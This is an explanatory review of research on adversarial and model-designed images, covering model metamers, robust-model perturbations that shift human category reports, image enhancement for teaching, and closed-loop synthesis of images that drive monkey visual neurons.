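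### Images that a network treats as the original

Fooling images are designed around a network's answer, but in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) designed images around its internal activity. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network.

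To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity $A$ at one stage while it processed a natural photograph. They then started from random noise and used gradient descent to change the pixels until the new image's activity $A'$ was close to $A$, by minimising

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

Each stage of these networks depends only on the one before, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage and get the same label. This is roughly the reverse of an adversarial example, which changes the label while barely changing the picture.

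If a network ignored the same differences between images as people do, people would recognise its metamers as well as the original photographs. Feather and colleagues had about 20 people per experiment sort the images into 16 categories. People did well on metamers from the networks' early stages, which stay close to the photograph. At the latest stages, their performance fell nearly to chance (one in 16) for all ten standard networks. Many of these images look like noise, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. Five of the networks were ranked on a well-known benchmark for predicting brain responses, three of them first, second and fourth.

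Robust models produced more recognisable metamers, although those from late stages were still less recognisable than natural photographs. Among 25 robust models, the correlation between robustness and people's recognition was 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant.

Other networks also generally failed to recognize the metamers of a standard network. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks detect. A designer who adjusts an image until a network's internal activity matches "lion" may therefore produce an image that is equivalent to a lion for that network alone.

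### Images on which robust models disagree

Robust models are the best candidates for designing images for people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took two models at a time and searched for an image that one confidently labeled, for example, "lion" and the other "race car", then asked people which of the two labels fit better.

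The researchers searched with the help of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the results would contain object-like forms. BigGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture. An algorithm varied the numbers to minimise

$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(A \mid x)$ is the probability that one model gives to class $A$ for the image $x$, and $f_\phi(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to class $B$. The sum is small only if both models are confident in their different answers. With six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty participants chose between the two labels without a time limit and also reported how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

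Each model predicted people's choices at about chance level on images designed to make it disagree with another model, with accuracy ranging from 48.6% to 51.3%. The majority judgement of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The images weren't simply ambiguous, because the models still scored between 45.3% and 54.5% when all ten people agreed.

The two models give opposite answers on every image, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average about 50% whatever people choose. The finding is that no model scored clearly higher than the others. If one of them had categorised images as people do, it would have agreed with people's choices on nearly all of its images. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating choices that followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

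A fairer estimate of the general gap comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, which is much better than chance but 14 points below the 81.3% agreement between two participants. Even this estimate doesn't apply to everyday photographs, because the search had selected images that robust models disagreed on. Larger and more robust models did no better than the others.

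### Eyes, brains and experience

There are many differences between people and networks that could produce such a gap, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

The eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a perturbation which depends on fine detail outside that area can't affect perception. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that treating a picture as if an eye were fixed on one part of it weakens a perturbation's effect on networks. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, but they think the reason may be the limits of human eyesight, or even of the screen, rather than how people classify objects.

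Blur probably explains part of people's resistance to faint perturbations, but it can't explain why they don't see a bold orange curve as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues add that networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes clearly. Designers can also build the blur into a network, as Elsayed and colleagues did.

The roles of eye movements and feedback connections are harder to assess. People combine information from several fixations as they look around a scene. The visual cortex also has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, whereas the networks that Elsayed and colleagues used only pass signals forward. Both differences would give people a chance to correct a first impression, and the effect of those perturbations mostly disappeared when people had longer to look. But longer viewing allows more eye movements,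 more feedback and more deliberate thought, so this result doesn't show which of them is responsible. The foveation paper suggests that a network combining several fixations might resist attack better, but it still calls human robustness "a remaining puzzle".

People's experience is also richer than a collection of labelled photographs. Dujmović and colleagues suggest that more representative training data might bring networks closer to people, but simply adding images may not be enough. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on much larger collections of images still produced unrecognisable metamers, as did self-supervised networks, which learn without category labels. The experiments did not test the effect of experience like a child's years of moving about and handling objects.

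Another proposal is that people use vision for many purposes, while most networks are trained for one. A network that only names objects can discard anything that doesn't help with naming, but a person also needs to judge distances, pick things up and read faces. Feather and colleagues mention this difference when they explain why they asked people only to recognise metamers, a more lenient test than asking whether a metamer and its original look identical. The self-supervised networks weren't trained to name anything and failed anyway, which hints that the naming task in particular isn't to blame. But they also had only one objective, so a fair test would need networks trained for several.

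People also understand a picture as a view of a three-dimensional scene, in which an orange remains an orange whatever the texture of its skin. Networks' mistakes when an object's pose changes fit this explanation. Dujmović and colleagues predict that networks would stop making bizarre errors if they identified objects by shape and by the relations between parts, which also fits, but one related result doesn't support their prediction. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks, which makes texture less useful and shape more so, and found that these networks' metamers were just as unrecognisable.

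### Patterns that people don't use

In the best-supported explanation, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. A network is trained only to be accurate, so a faint pattern spread over the whole image is as useful to it as a pair of ears if both predict "cat" equally well.

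They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

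A feature is non-robust if it helps classify ordinary photographs but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. On this account, an adversarial perturbation towards "cat" adds a real but fragile sign of cats.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a new label to each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each picture slightly until a standard model gave it that label. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained new networks only on these altered pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs.

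The networks got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". Everything a person could see in those pictures was paired with the wrong label, yet the networks still got 43.7% right. They can only have learned what cats look like from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain information that holds for real cats.

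This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same fragile patterns. Consistent with this, the kinds of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that several research groups tried to challenge the findings but replicated and extended them instead. It suggests that people miss these patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in something spread across a whole image.

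The experiments show that networks can use these patterns, but they don't directly measure whether people can. Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight bias in people's choices, which suggests that people may be somewhat sensitive to the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as one cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial images, though they say researchers still haven't agreed on the basic mechanism. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features that all overlap with "cat", and the small effects add up. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into as few as 20 units,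 more overlap made attacks more effective, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training, and an indirect measure suggested that it reduced overlap there too.

The two accounts differ on whether someone designing an adversarial image could hope to influence people. A person who has seen many cats could in principle respond to a perturbation that contains real visual features of cats. But there is no reason to expect a response if the perturbation depends on how a network packs its features together and the brain packs them differently.

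### Using a machine as the guide

Anyone who uses a network to design images for people needs to predict whether an image will work. The network's confidence is a poor predictor, since it was equally high for the penguin images that people found most and least convincing. Agreement among many networks isn't much better, because people rejected labels that at least nine out of ten networks agreed on.

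Optimising an image harder against a model can even make that model worse at predicting people's responses to it. Reznik and colleagues' four models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on images built to make other models disagree, but only about half the time on images built to make the models themselves disagree. A search that pushes a model towards a confident answer finds that model's peculiarities as well as anything it has in common with people. A designer would do better to check each image on models that weren't used to make it, though even those models predicted people's responses clearly less well than another person did.

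An image can still affect both people and machines, because the two partly agree. Images made with robust models can steer which category people report, as the next section describes. But the designer has to find out which images work by showing them to people. Zhou and Firestone couldn't tell in advance which of their images people would decipher, and they suspect that human viewers may always need to check such attacks.

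The gap also doesn't prove that people are safe. Reznik and colleagues discuss neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that brains may have their own weaknesses, hidden because experimenters can't easily search for images that would mislead a particular person. If these weaknesses vary between people as much as they do between robust models, an image tuned to one person's brain would have little effect on most others.

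## Image changes designed with robust models

Gaziv and colleagues found that small perturbations from standard models barely changed the categories people reported, but perturbations from robust models made most participants name the wrong animal. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of reports did not match the photograph's original category. When the researchers chose a particular wrong answer in advance, about 60% of reports matched it. This seems to be the largest published effect for perturbations of this size.

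The 119 participants did the task online, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants saw each picture for about three times as long as those in the 2018 study, with no burst of random patterns afterward, and had no time limit for answering. Of the 130 trials in a session, 100 used the pictures being tested.

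The researchers designed the perturbations with four versions of the ResNet-50 network. One was a standard model, and the other three had trained on adversarial examples of different strengths. Since all four had the same architecture, differences in how their perturbations affected people almost certainly came from the training. For each photograph, the researchers made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one toward each of the other categories.

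### What the 90% and the 60% measure

The 90% figure doesn't show whether people clearly saw a different animal or saw no animal at all. Someone who saw only a mess and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would choose a category other than the original eight times in nine, or 89% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues didn't offer a "Cannot tell" button, which the test described in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds to avoid this problem.

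Guessing can't explain the 60%, because random pressing would match the target only 11% of the time. Even 11% is a generous baseline. People got 11.6% of the unaltered photographs wrong, and if those errors were spread over eight wrong answers, each answer came up about 1.5% of the time. The correction for guessing that applied to the pairs of pictures works here too, with nine options instead of two:

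$$p + \frac{1-p}{9} = 0.60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.55$$

Under this model, the perturbation determined about 55% of the reports. The same calculation gave 4% for the faintest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used, although those were about a tenth as strong and the task was different.

The published percentages include a small upward adjustment for inattention. The researchers estimated how often each participant answered at random from trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person would never get wrong. If that rate is $\gamma$ and the raw share of target reports is $\hat{p}$, the adjusted share is

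$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The average $\gamma$ was 4.9%. For a participant with that rate, an adjusted 60% corresponds to a raw 57.6%, so the adjustment hardly matters.

The 60% is a share of reports pooled over many pictures and people, so it doesn't show what share of viewers a given picture affects. The researchers required only that at least two people judged each picture. Every picture may have convinced 60% of its viewers, or 60% of the pictures may have convinced everybody and the rest nobody. The second case would suit an attacker much better, since he could keep only the pictures that worked. Gaziv and colleagues list as an open question which of these perturbations work on all people and which only on some.

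### Other pictures, other targets and longer looks

To test whether the perturbations worked only on the kind of photograph that the model trained on, the researchers repeated the targeted test, still at a budget of 30, with three other kinds of starting picture. Reports matched the target 51% of the time for photographs of the same nine categories from a different source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The noise results were uneven, and the pictures for some categories often looked unconvincing.

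They also tried targets that the model had no label for, including koala, lobster, octopus and zebra. For each new animal, they averaged the network's internal activity over 60 photographs, then adjusted the starting picture so that the activity it produced was closer to that average. This also worked, though less well on average. When they aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people reported both for many of the pictures. Three at once was much harder to achieve within the same limit on changes to the picture.

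The check on viewing time is narrower than the main paper suggests. The paper reports that the disruption changed little across exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the researchers ran this check only with untargeted perturbations, at a budget of 20. Nobody has reported whether the 60% for chosen targets holds at 800 milliseconds. Still, the disruption didn't fade with more viewing time, whereas the effect in the 2018 study mostly did. Because the exposures stopped at 800 milliseconds, the check doesn't cover someone who studies a picture on a phone.

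### Why robust models draw recognisable shapes

Training a robust model resembles a contest. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, an attack first looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that hurts the model most. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it gives the correct label anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_{tr}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

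Here $L$ is the loss, and $\varepsilon_{tr}$ is the budget of the attack during training. Gaziv and colleagues used training budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

A made-up example shows how robust training changes a model. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs are 1 unit apart in a faint texture spread over the whole picture, and 20 units apart in the shape of the face. A standard model uses both differences because both help it tell cats from dogs. In robust training, an attacker can change each picture by up to 3 units. That is enough to push a cat's texture well past the dogs', so texture no longer helps the model tell them apart. Changing the face shape by 3 units leaves the cat firmly on the cat side, so the model learns to rely on the face.

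Following a model's gradient adds the features the model relies on to the image, whether those are faint textures that look like grain to a person or visible faces and outlines. Robust training leaves a model with mostly what Ilyas and colleagues call robust features, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, gives this as the reason perturbations from robust models show salient features of the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a compatible explanation, that robust training brings the gradients closer to the image manifold, the small region of all possible pixel arrangements that contains natural-looking pictures.

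The link also holds for other training methods. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, pushed pictures toward a target class using models made robust by randomized smoothing, which bases the answer on many noisy copies of a picture. The results resembled the target, while a standard network generally produces a grainy version of the original. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained models directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and those models were harder to attack. *MAME* (2025) applied the same image-changing settings to three networks with the same architecture. The robust network produced clear changes, but the standard one and one trained on stylised pictures did not, particularly at the higher layers.

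More robustness isn't always better for steering people. The model with a training budget of 3 had the strongest effect on participants, the one with a budget of 1 did much worse, and the one with a budget of 10 was somewhat less efficient than the best. Models trained under the L∞ norm were also clearly weaker. Even with the best model, the perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a second network of the same type. Reznik and colleagues also made robust models disagree on certain images, which shows that such models keep peculiarities of their own.

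### How small is a "low-norm" change?

Gaziv and colleagues call perturbations up to a budget of 30 "low-norm". Their pictures have 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values, and each value lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value:

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077, \qquad 0.077 \times 255 \approx 20$$

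So a budget of 30 allows an average change of about 20 levels out of 255.

| L2 distance | Average change, in levels out of 255 | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Typical limit in studies of attacks on machines |
| 20 | 13 | The check on viewing time |
| 30 | 20 | The main results |
| About 130 | 85 | Median distance between two natural photographs |
| 388 | 255 | From a black picture to a white one |

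The attack limits only the total change, so parts of an image can change much more than the average. If it changed only a tenth of the values, it could move each by about 62 levels. A budget of 30 would also let it turn a black square of 17 by 17 pixels completely white.

The researchers called this small for two reasons. One is that 30 is less than a quarter of the usual distance between photographs. The other is that random noise of the same size barely affects recognition. People's error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Neither reason concerns whether people can see the change, and an average of 20 levels is generally easy to see. For comparison, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, reports that a perturbation of size 5 was too faint for people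 to detect as noise in a pilot experiment. Gaziv and colleagues warn that malicious actors might learn to disrupt people's perception "subtly and non-consensually". They didn't ask participants whether the pictures looked altered, so it is unknown how subtle the effective changes are.

People's tolerance of random noise is also a poor guide to their tolerance of designed changes. Noise with a norm of 30 is spread over 150,528 independent directions, so it typically moves the picture by only about 0.077 in any one of them. A perturbation of the same norm designed to follow a single direction moves the picture the full 30 along it, nearly 400 times as far. Before this experiment, researchers had mostly assumed that people's reports were stable under any change of this size, but they had tested only noise and perturbations designed with standard models.

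A third comparison rules out simple blending as a way to get the same effect. The researchers blended each starting photograph with a real photograph from the target category until the change reached the budget. Photographs are typically 130 apart, so a budget of 30 moves the image about 23% of the way to the target photograph, producing a faint double exposure. Within the low-norm range, people reported the target category no more often for these blends than for unaltered photographs.

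### Did the picture fool people, or did it change?

If a perturbation gives a dog claws and a shell, a participant who presses "crab" has correctly reported what the picture now shows, and it seems odd to say they were tricked. Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their own experiment had fooled participants or had replaced the image with one that belongs to a different class. They could answer that it had fooled participants, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal.

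Gaziv and colleagues can't give the same answer. They count a report as an error whenever it differs from the starting photograph's label, and they put the word "error" in quotation marks. They didn't ask anyone to label the altered pictures without a time limit.

The evidence they do have mostly supports the objection. Mistakes made in a hurry should become rarer as people get more time, but the disruption stayed about the same up to 800 milliseconds. Responses to the pictures that began as random noise are even harder to explain as mistakes. Those pictures started with no animal to misidentify, yet 70% of reports named the one that the perturbation was meant to add. People probably could not have known which animal to name unless something like it was visible in the picture.

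The best reply is that the perturbation changes the pixels far less than painting in a new object would. The blends used parts of real crabs under the same limit on pixel changes, and they had no effect. The designed perturbation probably works by strengthening some of the photograph's existing contours and weakening others until a dog's legs look like a crab's. Gaziv and colleagues saw something similar in the pictures aimed at two categories, where the tight limit led the model to combine features of both animals instead of placing them side by side. On this view, they discovered that a small change to the pixels can often turn a photograph of one animal into a picture of a quite different one. They call these short routes "wormholes".

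I think this reply successfully defends the finding about vision, but it doesn't show that anyone was fooled. A small stroke turns an O into a Q, and a reader who then reads it as a Q is correct, however few pixels the stroke covers.

 

Such a picture can still mislead a viewer who takes it for an unedited photograph, but only in the same way as the forged photograph of a flooded street. The picture openly shows the crab, so even a 100% success rate in this experiment would not be an example of thought implantation.

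A further experiment could settle how much of the effect comes from people misperceiving the picture. Researchers could let people study each altered picture for as long as they like, then ask what it shows and whether someone has tampered with it, with "Cannot tell" as an option. If people went back to "dog" after a careful look, the brief exposure had fooled them, but if they still answered "crab", the perturbation had changed what the picture shows.

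### Helping people learn difficult categories

The same technique can also push people toward the correct answer. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust models to raise the score of a picture's true category, for example to make a moth look more typical of its species. Gaziv and DiCarlo worked on both this study and the 2023 one.

In the first test, 62 participants saw photographs of familiar animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions enhanced with an L2 budget of 20. Three ordinary enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe's Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

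In the main experiments, novices learned to sort photographs of four moth species, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. The moth and lesion categories had arbitrary Greek names that gave no clues. Participants completed 128 training trials and found out the right answer after each one. They then sorted 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

The researchers enhanced one group's early pictures, starting with a budget of 8 and halving it after each block of 16 trials, until the last two blocks used unaltered pictures. They also began this group on pictures the model rated as easy and gradually added harder ones. A control group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures.

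The trained group did better on the final test in all three tasks. The paper's main figure, a gain of 33% to 72%, is the relative increase in the margin above chance. For skin lesions, for example, accuracy rose from 38% to 47%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin grew from about 13 points to about 22. Training also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of trials.

Talbot and colleagues then tested the two changes separately and shuffled the order of the training pictures to see whether going from easy to hard mattered.

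| Training | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures, fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone gave most of the benefit, and selecting easy pictures as well didn't improve accuracy significantly. The altered pictures affected how people judged unaltered ones later, at least until the test at the end of the session. None of the experiments on steering people's reports had tested for such an effect. But the participants here knew they were learning and saw the correct label after every picture, and the enhancement made the relevant features, such as the spots on a moth's wings, easier to notice.

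The method could also teach something false. Talbot and colleagues found that strongly enhanced pictures of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, although real benign moles vary a good deal. Their skin lesion images also show mostly pale skin, and they worry that enhanced pictures might pass this bias on to learners. A trainee could form a mistaken idea of what melanoma looks like without being told it. That would be closer to an implanted belief than anything in the crab and dog pictures, but it would still come from many labelled examples, not a single image. The researchers raise this as a risk and didn't test for it.

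### Later attempts to steer what people report

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiment, although Gaziv and colleagues have released their code for making the images and running the task. The *L-WISE* results support the experiment's findings indirectly, since image changes designed with robust models shifted people's reports in a new task, but the teams overlap.

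Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that different people read differently. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, they generated handwritten digits that lie between two categories, such as 3 and 7. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steered it so that one classifier would label the picture a 3 and another would label it a 7. The diffusion model keeps the results looking like handwriting, so this method doesn't depend on robust classifiers.

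After exclusions, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. For many of those pictures, though, almost everyone chose the same digit. The pictures are ambiguous by design and have no original label, so it makes little sense to ask whether they fool anyone.

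A follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), applies the idea to emotions. Sixty-six participants named the expressions on generated faces from a set of 1,678, and they often disagreed. Naming an expression is closer to a social judgement than naming a digit is, but the participants were still reporting what they saw in a picture.

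Wei and colleagues also tried to tailor digits to particular people. Eighteen participants labelled about 500 digits each in the laboratory, and the researchers adjusted a separate model to each person's answers. They then generated new digits for pairs of participants, intending one person to see, for example, a 3 and the other a 7. The pairs split between the two intended digits about 3% more often than with untailored pictures, and when they split, each person saw the digit intended for them about 12% more often. With an untailored picture, either person should be about equally likely to be the one who sees the 3, so tailoring improved the odds only modestly, despite using hundreds of answers from each person.

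## Images designed to control activity in the brain

In the experiments described so far, researchers judged an image by what people said about it. Neuroscientists have also designed images to produce a chosen response in the brain, which they measure through nerve cell activity or, in people, changes in blood flow. Some of these images work very well. For example, a photograph that looks almost unaltered can activate a monkey's brain cells more strongly than ordinary photographs do. But most of these experiments didn't test whether the viewer noticed any difference, and none measured a belief.

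Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Most of the neurons in these studies belong to the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects. V1 comes first, V4 is in the middle, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is at the end. Some IT neurons respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as faces.

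### Record, fit, design and test

*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), a review, describes the usual method, known as a closed-loop experiment. It has four steps:

1. Researchers show an animal many images and record how strongly each neural site responds to each one. A site is the spot around one electrode, which often picks up several neurons at once.
2. They fit a model that predicts those responses. Usually they run the same images through a network that can already recognise objects, then look for the weighted sum of its internal activity that best predicts each site.
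3. They choose a target, such as a high response at one site, and adjust the pixels of a new image until the model predicts that response.
4. They show the new image to the animal and measure what the site actually does.

For site $i$ and image $x$, the fitted model is typically

$$\hat{r}_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal activity, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers that the researchers fit to the recordings. They can follow this formula's gradient just as an attacker follows a classifier's. The method is a transfer attack in which the substitute model has learned from the target's own brain. The fourth step is essential because an image can raise the model's prediction by exploiting a quirk of the model, and then the real neurons won't follow.

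Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used synthesized images to control neural activity in V4. The images raised activity at chosen sites above the levels that natural images produce. In a harder test, the researchers tried to activate one site strongly while keeping the other recorded sites quiet, and their images came closer to this than hundreds of natural images did. The researchers describe the control as not yet perfect.

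### Evolving images from live recordings

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used a neuron's responses to guide the creation of images, without fitting a model of the neuron. They used an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and started with 40 random grey textures. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds while a monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point. A computer ranked the pictures by the neuron's firing rate, kept the top ten, and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the number lists for the previous set. A session lasted one to three hours, with up to 250 rounds and as many as 10,000 presentations.

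The firing rate rose reliably in 45 of 46 experiments, across six monkeys. In 24 of the 46, the best evolved image also produced a clearly higher rate than the best natural image shown alongside it. The reverse happened once, and in the rest there was no clear difference.

Some of the images are recognisable. One neuron's images repeatedly converged on a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots, and five of the ten photographs that excited this neuron most showed a monkey's head and torso. Another neuron's images came to resemble an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw daily. Other images, such as one of a small black square, show no recognisable object.

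These pictures look strange and are easy to notice because the method doesn't limit how much they can differ from natural images. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized or rotated the pictures, the ranking of images by how strongly a neuron responded to them changed more for evolved images than for natural ones. A picture tuned for one distance and position on a laboratory screen might therefore lose some of its effect on a phone.

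Live evolution avoids the errors of a fitted model, and Ponce and colleagues report that their images could outdo images optimised with network models of the same neurons. But the method requires recording from the viewer's brain throughout the search. Researchers still use it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes sessions in which one neuron in V1, V4 or IT guided two searches at once, each with a different image generator.

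### Faces that change category

A higher firing rate might not change what the viewer sees. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used the same pictures to look for effects on both firing and perception. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patches of noise to look like human faces.

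One of their methods used a model of 22 face-selective neurons in a single monkey. They fitted the model to the neurons' responses to about 1,000 pictures of objects, and it explained about 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures. To turn a human face into a monkey face, they changed the pixels until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce. They compared this method with three others: designing images to fool 14 ordinary networks, blending in the most similar face from the other species, and using CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one category into another and uses no brain data.

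The average change, measured as root mean squared error, ranged from about 14 to 28 levels out of 255. The researchers considered the smallest change barely perceptible and the largest easy to see.

The two monkeys only looked at the pictures and didn't report what they saw. A computer program learned to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' responses, and it was right about 98% of the time for unaltered pictures. An altered human face counted as a success if the program classified the response to it as a response to a monkey face. At the largest change, this happened for 21% of the CycleGAN pictures, 19% of those made with the neuron model, and 10% of the simple blends. Going from monkey to human was easier, and the best method in that direction, blending after aligning the two faces, succeeded for 69% of the pictures.

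The CycleGAN changes worked on 16% of the pictures even when the pictures were upside down, so the neurons were probably responding to fragments of monkey faces in any orientation. The next best of the control methods reached only 4%.

People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds, then pressed a key to say what it showed, with no time limit. The pictures that changed the monkeys' neural responses tended to change people's answers too, and the two effects matched as closely as differences between individuals allowed. This is the most direct evidence that an image can change both neural activity and the category people report. Images designed against ordinary networks had almost no effect on either, even when the changes to the images were obvious.

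However, the neuron model contributed less than one might expect. CycleGAN did at least as well without any recordings, and plain blending was the best method for two of the three kinds of alteration. Blending had no effect in the 2023 "wormholes" experiment. It probably worked here because faces are alike. The closest monkey face among 250 differed from a typical human face by about 53 levels on average, so a change of 28 levels covers about half that difference. Two ordinary photographs differ by about 85. A picture halfway between a person and a monkey looks partly like a monkey, so Yuan and colleagues had changed what the picture showed, much as in the case of the dogs that turned into crabs.

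### How sensitive single sites are

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed image perturbations to change the responses of neural sites in monkeys as much as possible. They found the biological neurons about as susceptible as the corresponding units in robust models. This led them to question the expectation, shared by many researchers, that networks that copied brains more closely would be robust because brains are reputed to be.

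Robust models are far harder to fool than standard ones, so this doesn't mean a monkey's brain is as easily fooled as the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon. Still, it's surprising that small perturbations can change activity at single sites when small changes designed with standard models barely affect the categories people report. The difference may be partly because a report draws on a great many neurons. A perturbation designed to disrupt one site only has to work on that site, and the other neurons may still indicate "dog".

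### Pushing several sites in a chosen pattern

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) subtly altered natural photographs to try to raise activity in a chosen pattern across about ten IT sites while leaving activity otherwise unchanged.

On the first day, the researchers recorded each monkey's responses to at least 10,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight, they fitted a robust model to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the original and altered versions, usually about 40 times each. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

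They measured the intended effect and the side effects separately. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in response across $n$ sites, and let $\hat{u}$ be a list of length 1 that gives the chosen pattern. Then

$$\text{intended effect} = \Delta \cdot \hat{u}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u} \rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Changes in activity are measured in σ, the standard deviation of normal responses to natural images. A site's range from lowest to highest is about 4σ. Suppose an image is meant to raise activity at only one of ten sites. If activity rises by 3σ at that site and shifts by 1σ at each of the other nine, the intended effect is 3σ and the side effect is 1σ.

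When the researchers targeted single sites in a group of seven, firing rates at the three example sites they show rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average. The first site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second and averaged 514 with the altered photographs. The third normally fired between 27 and 164 times a second and averaged 152, near the top of its usual range.

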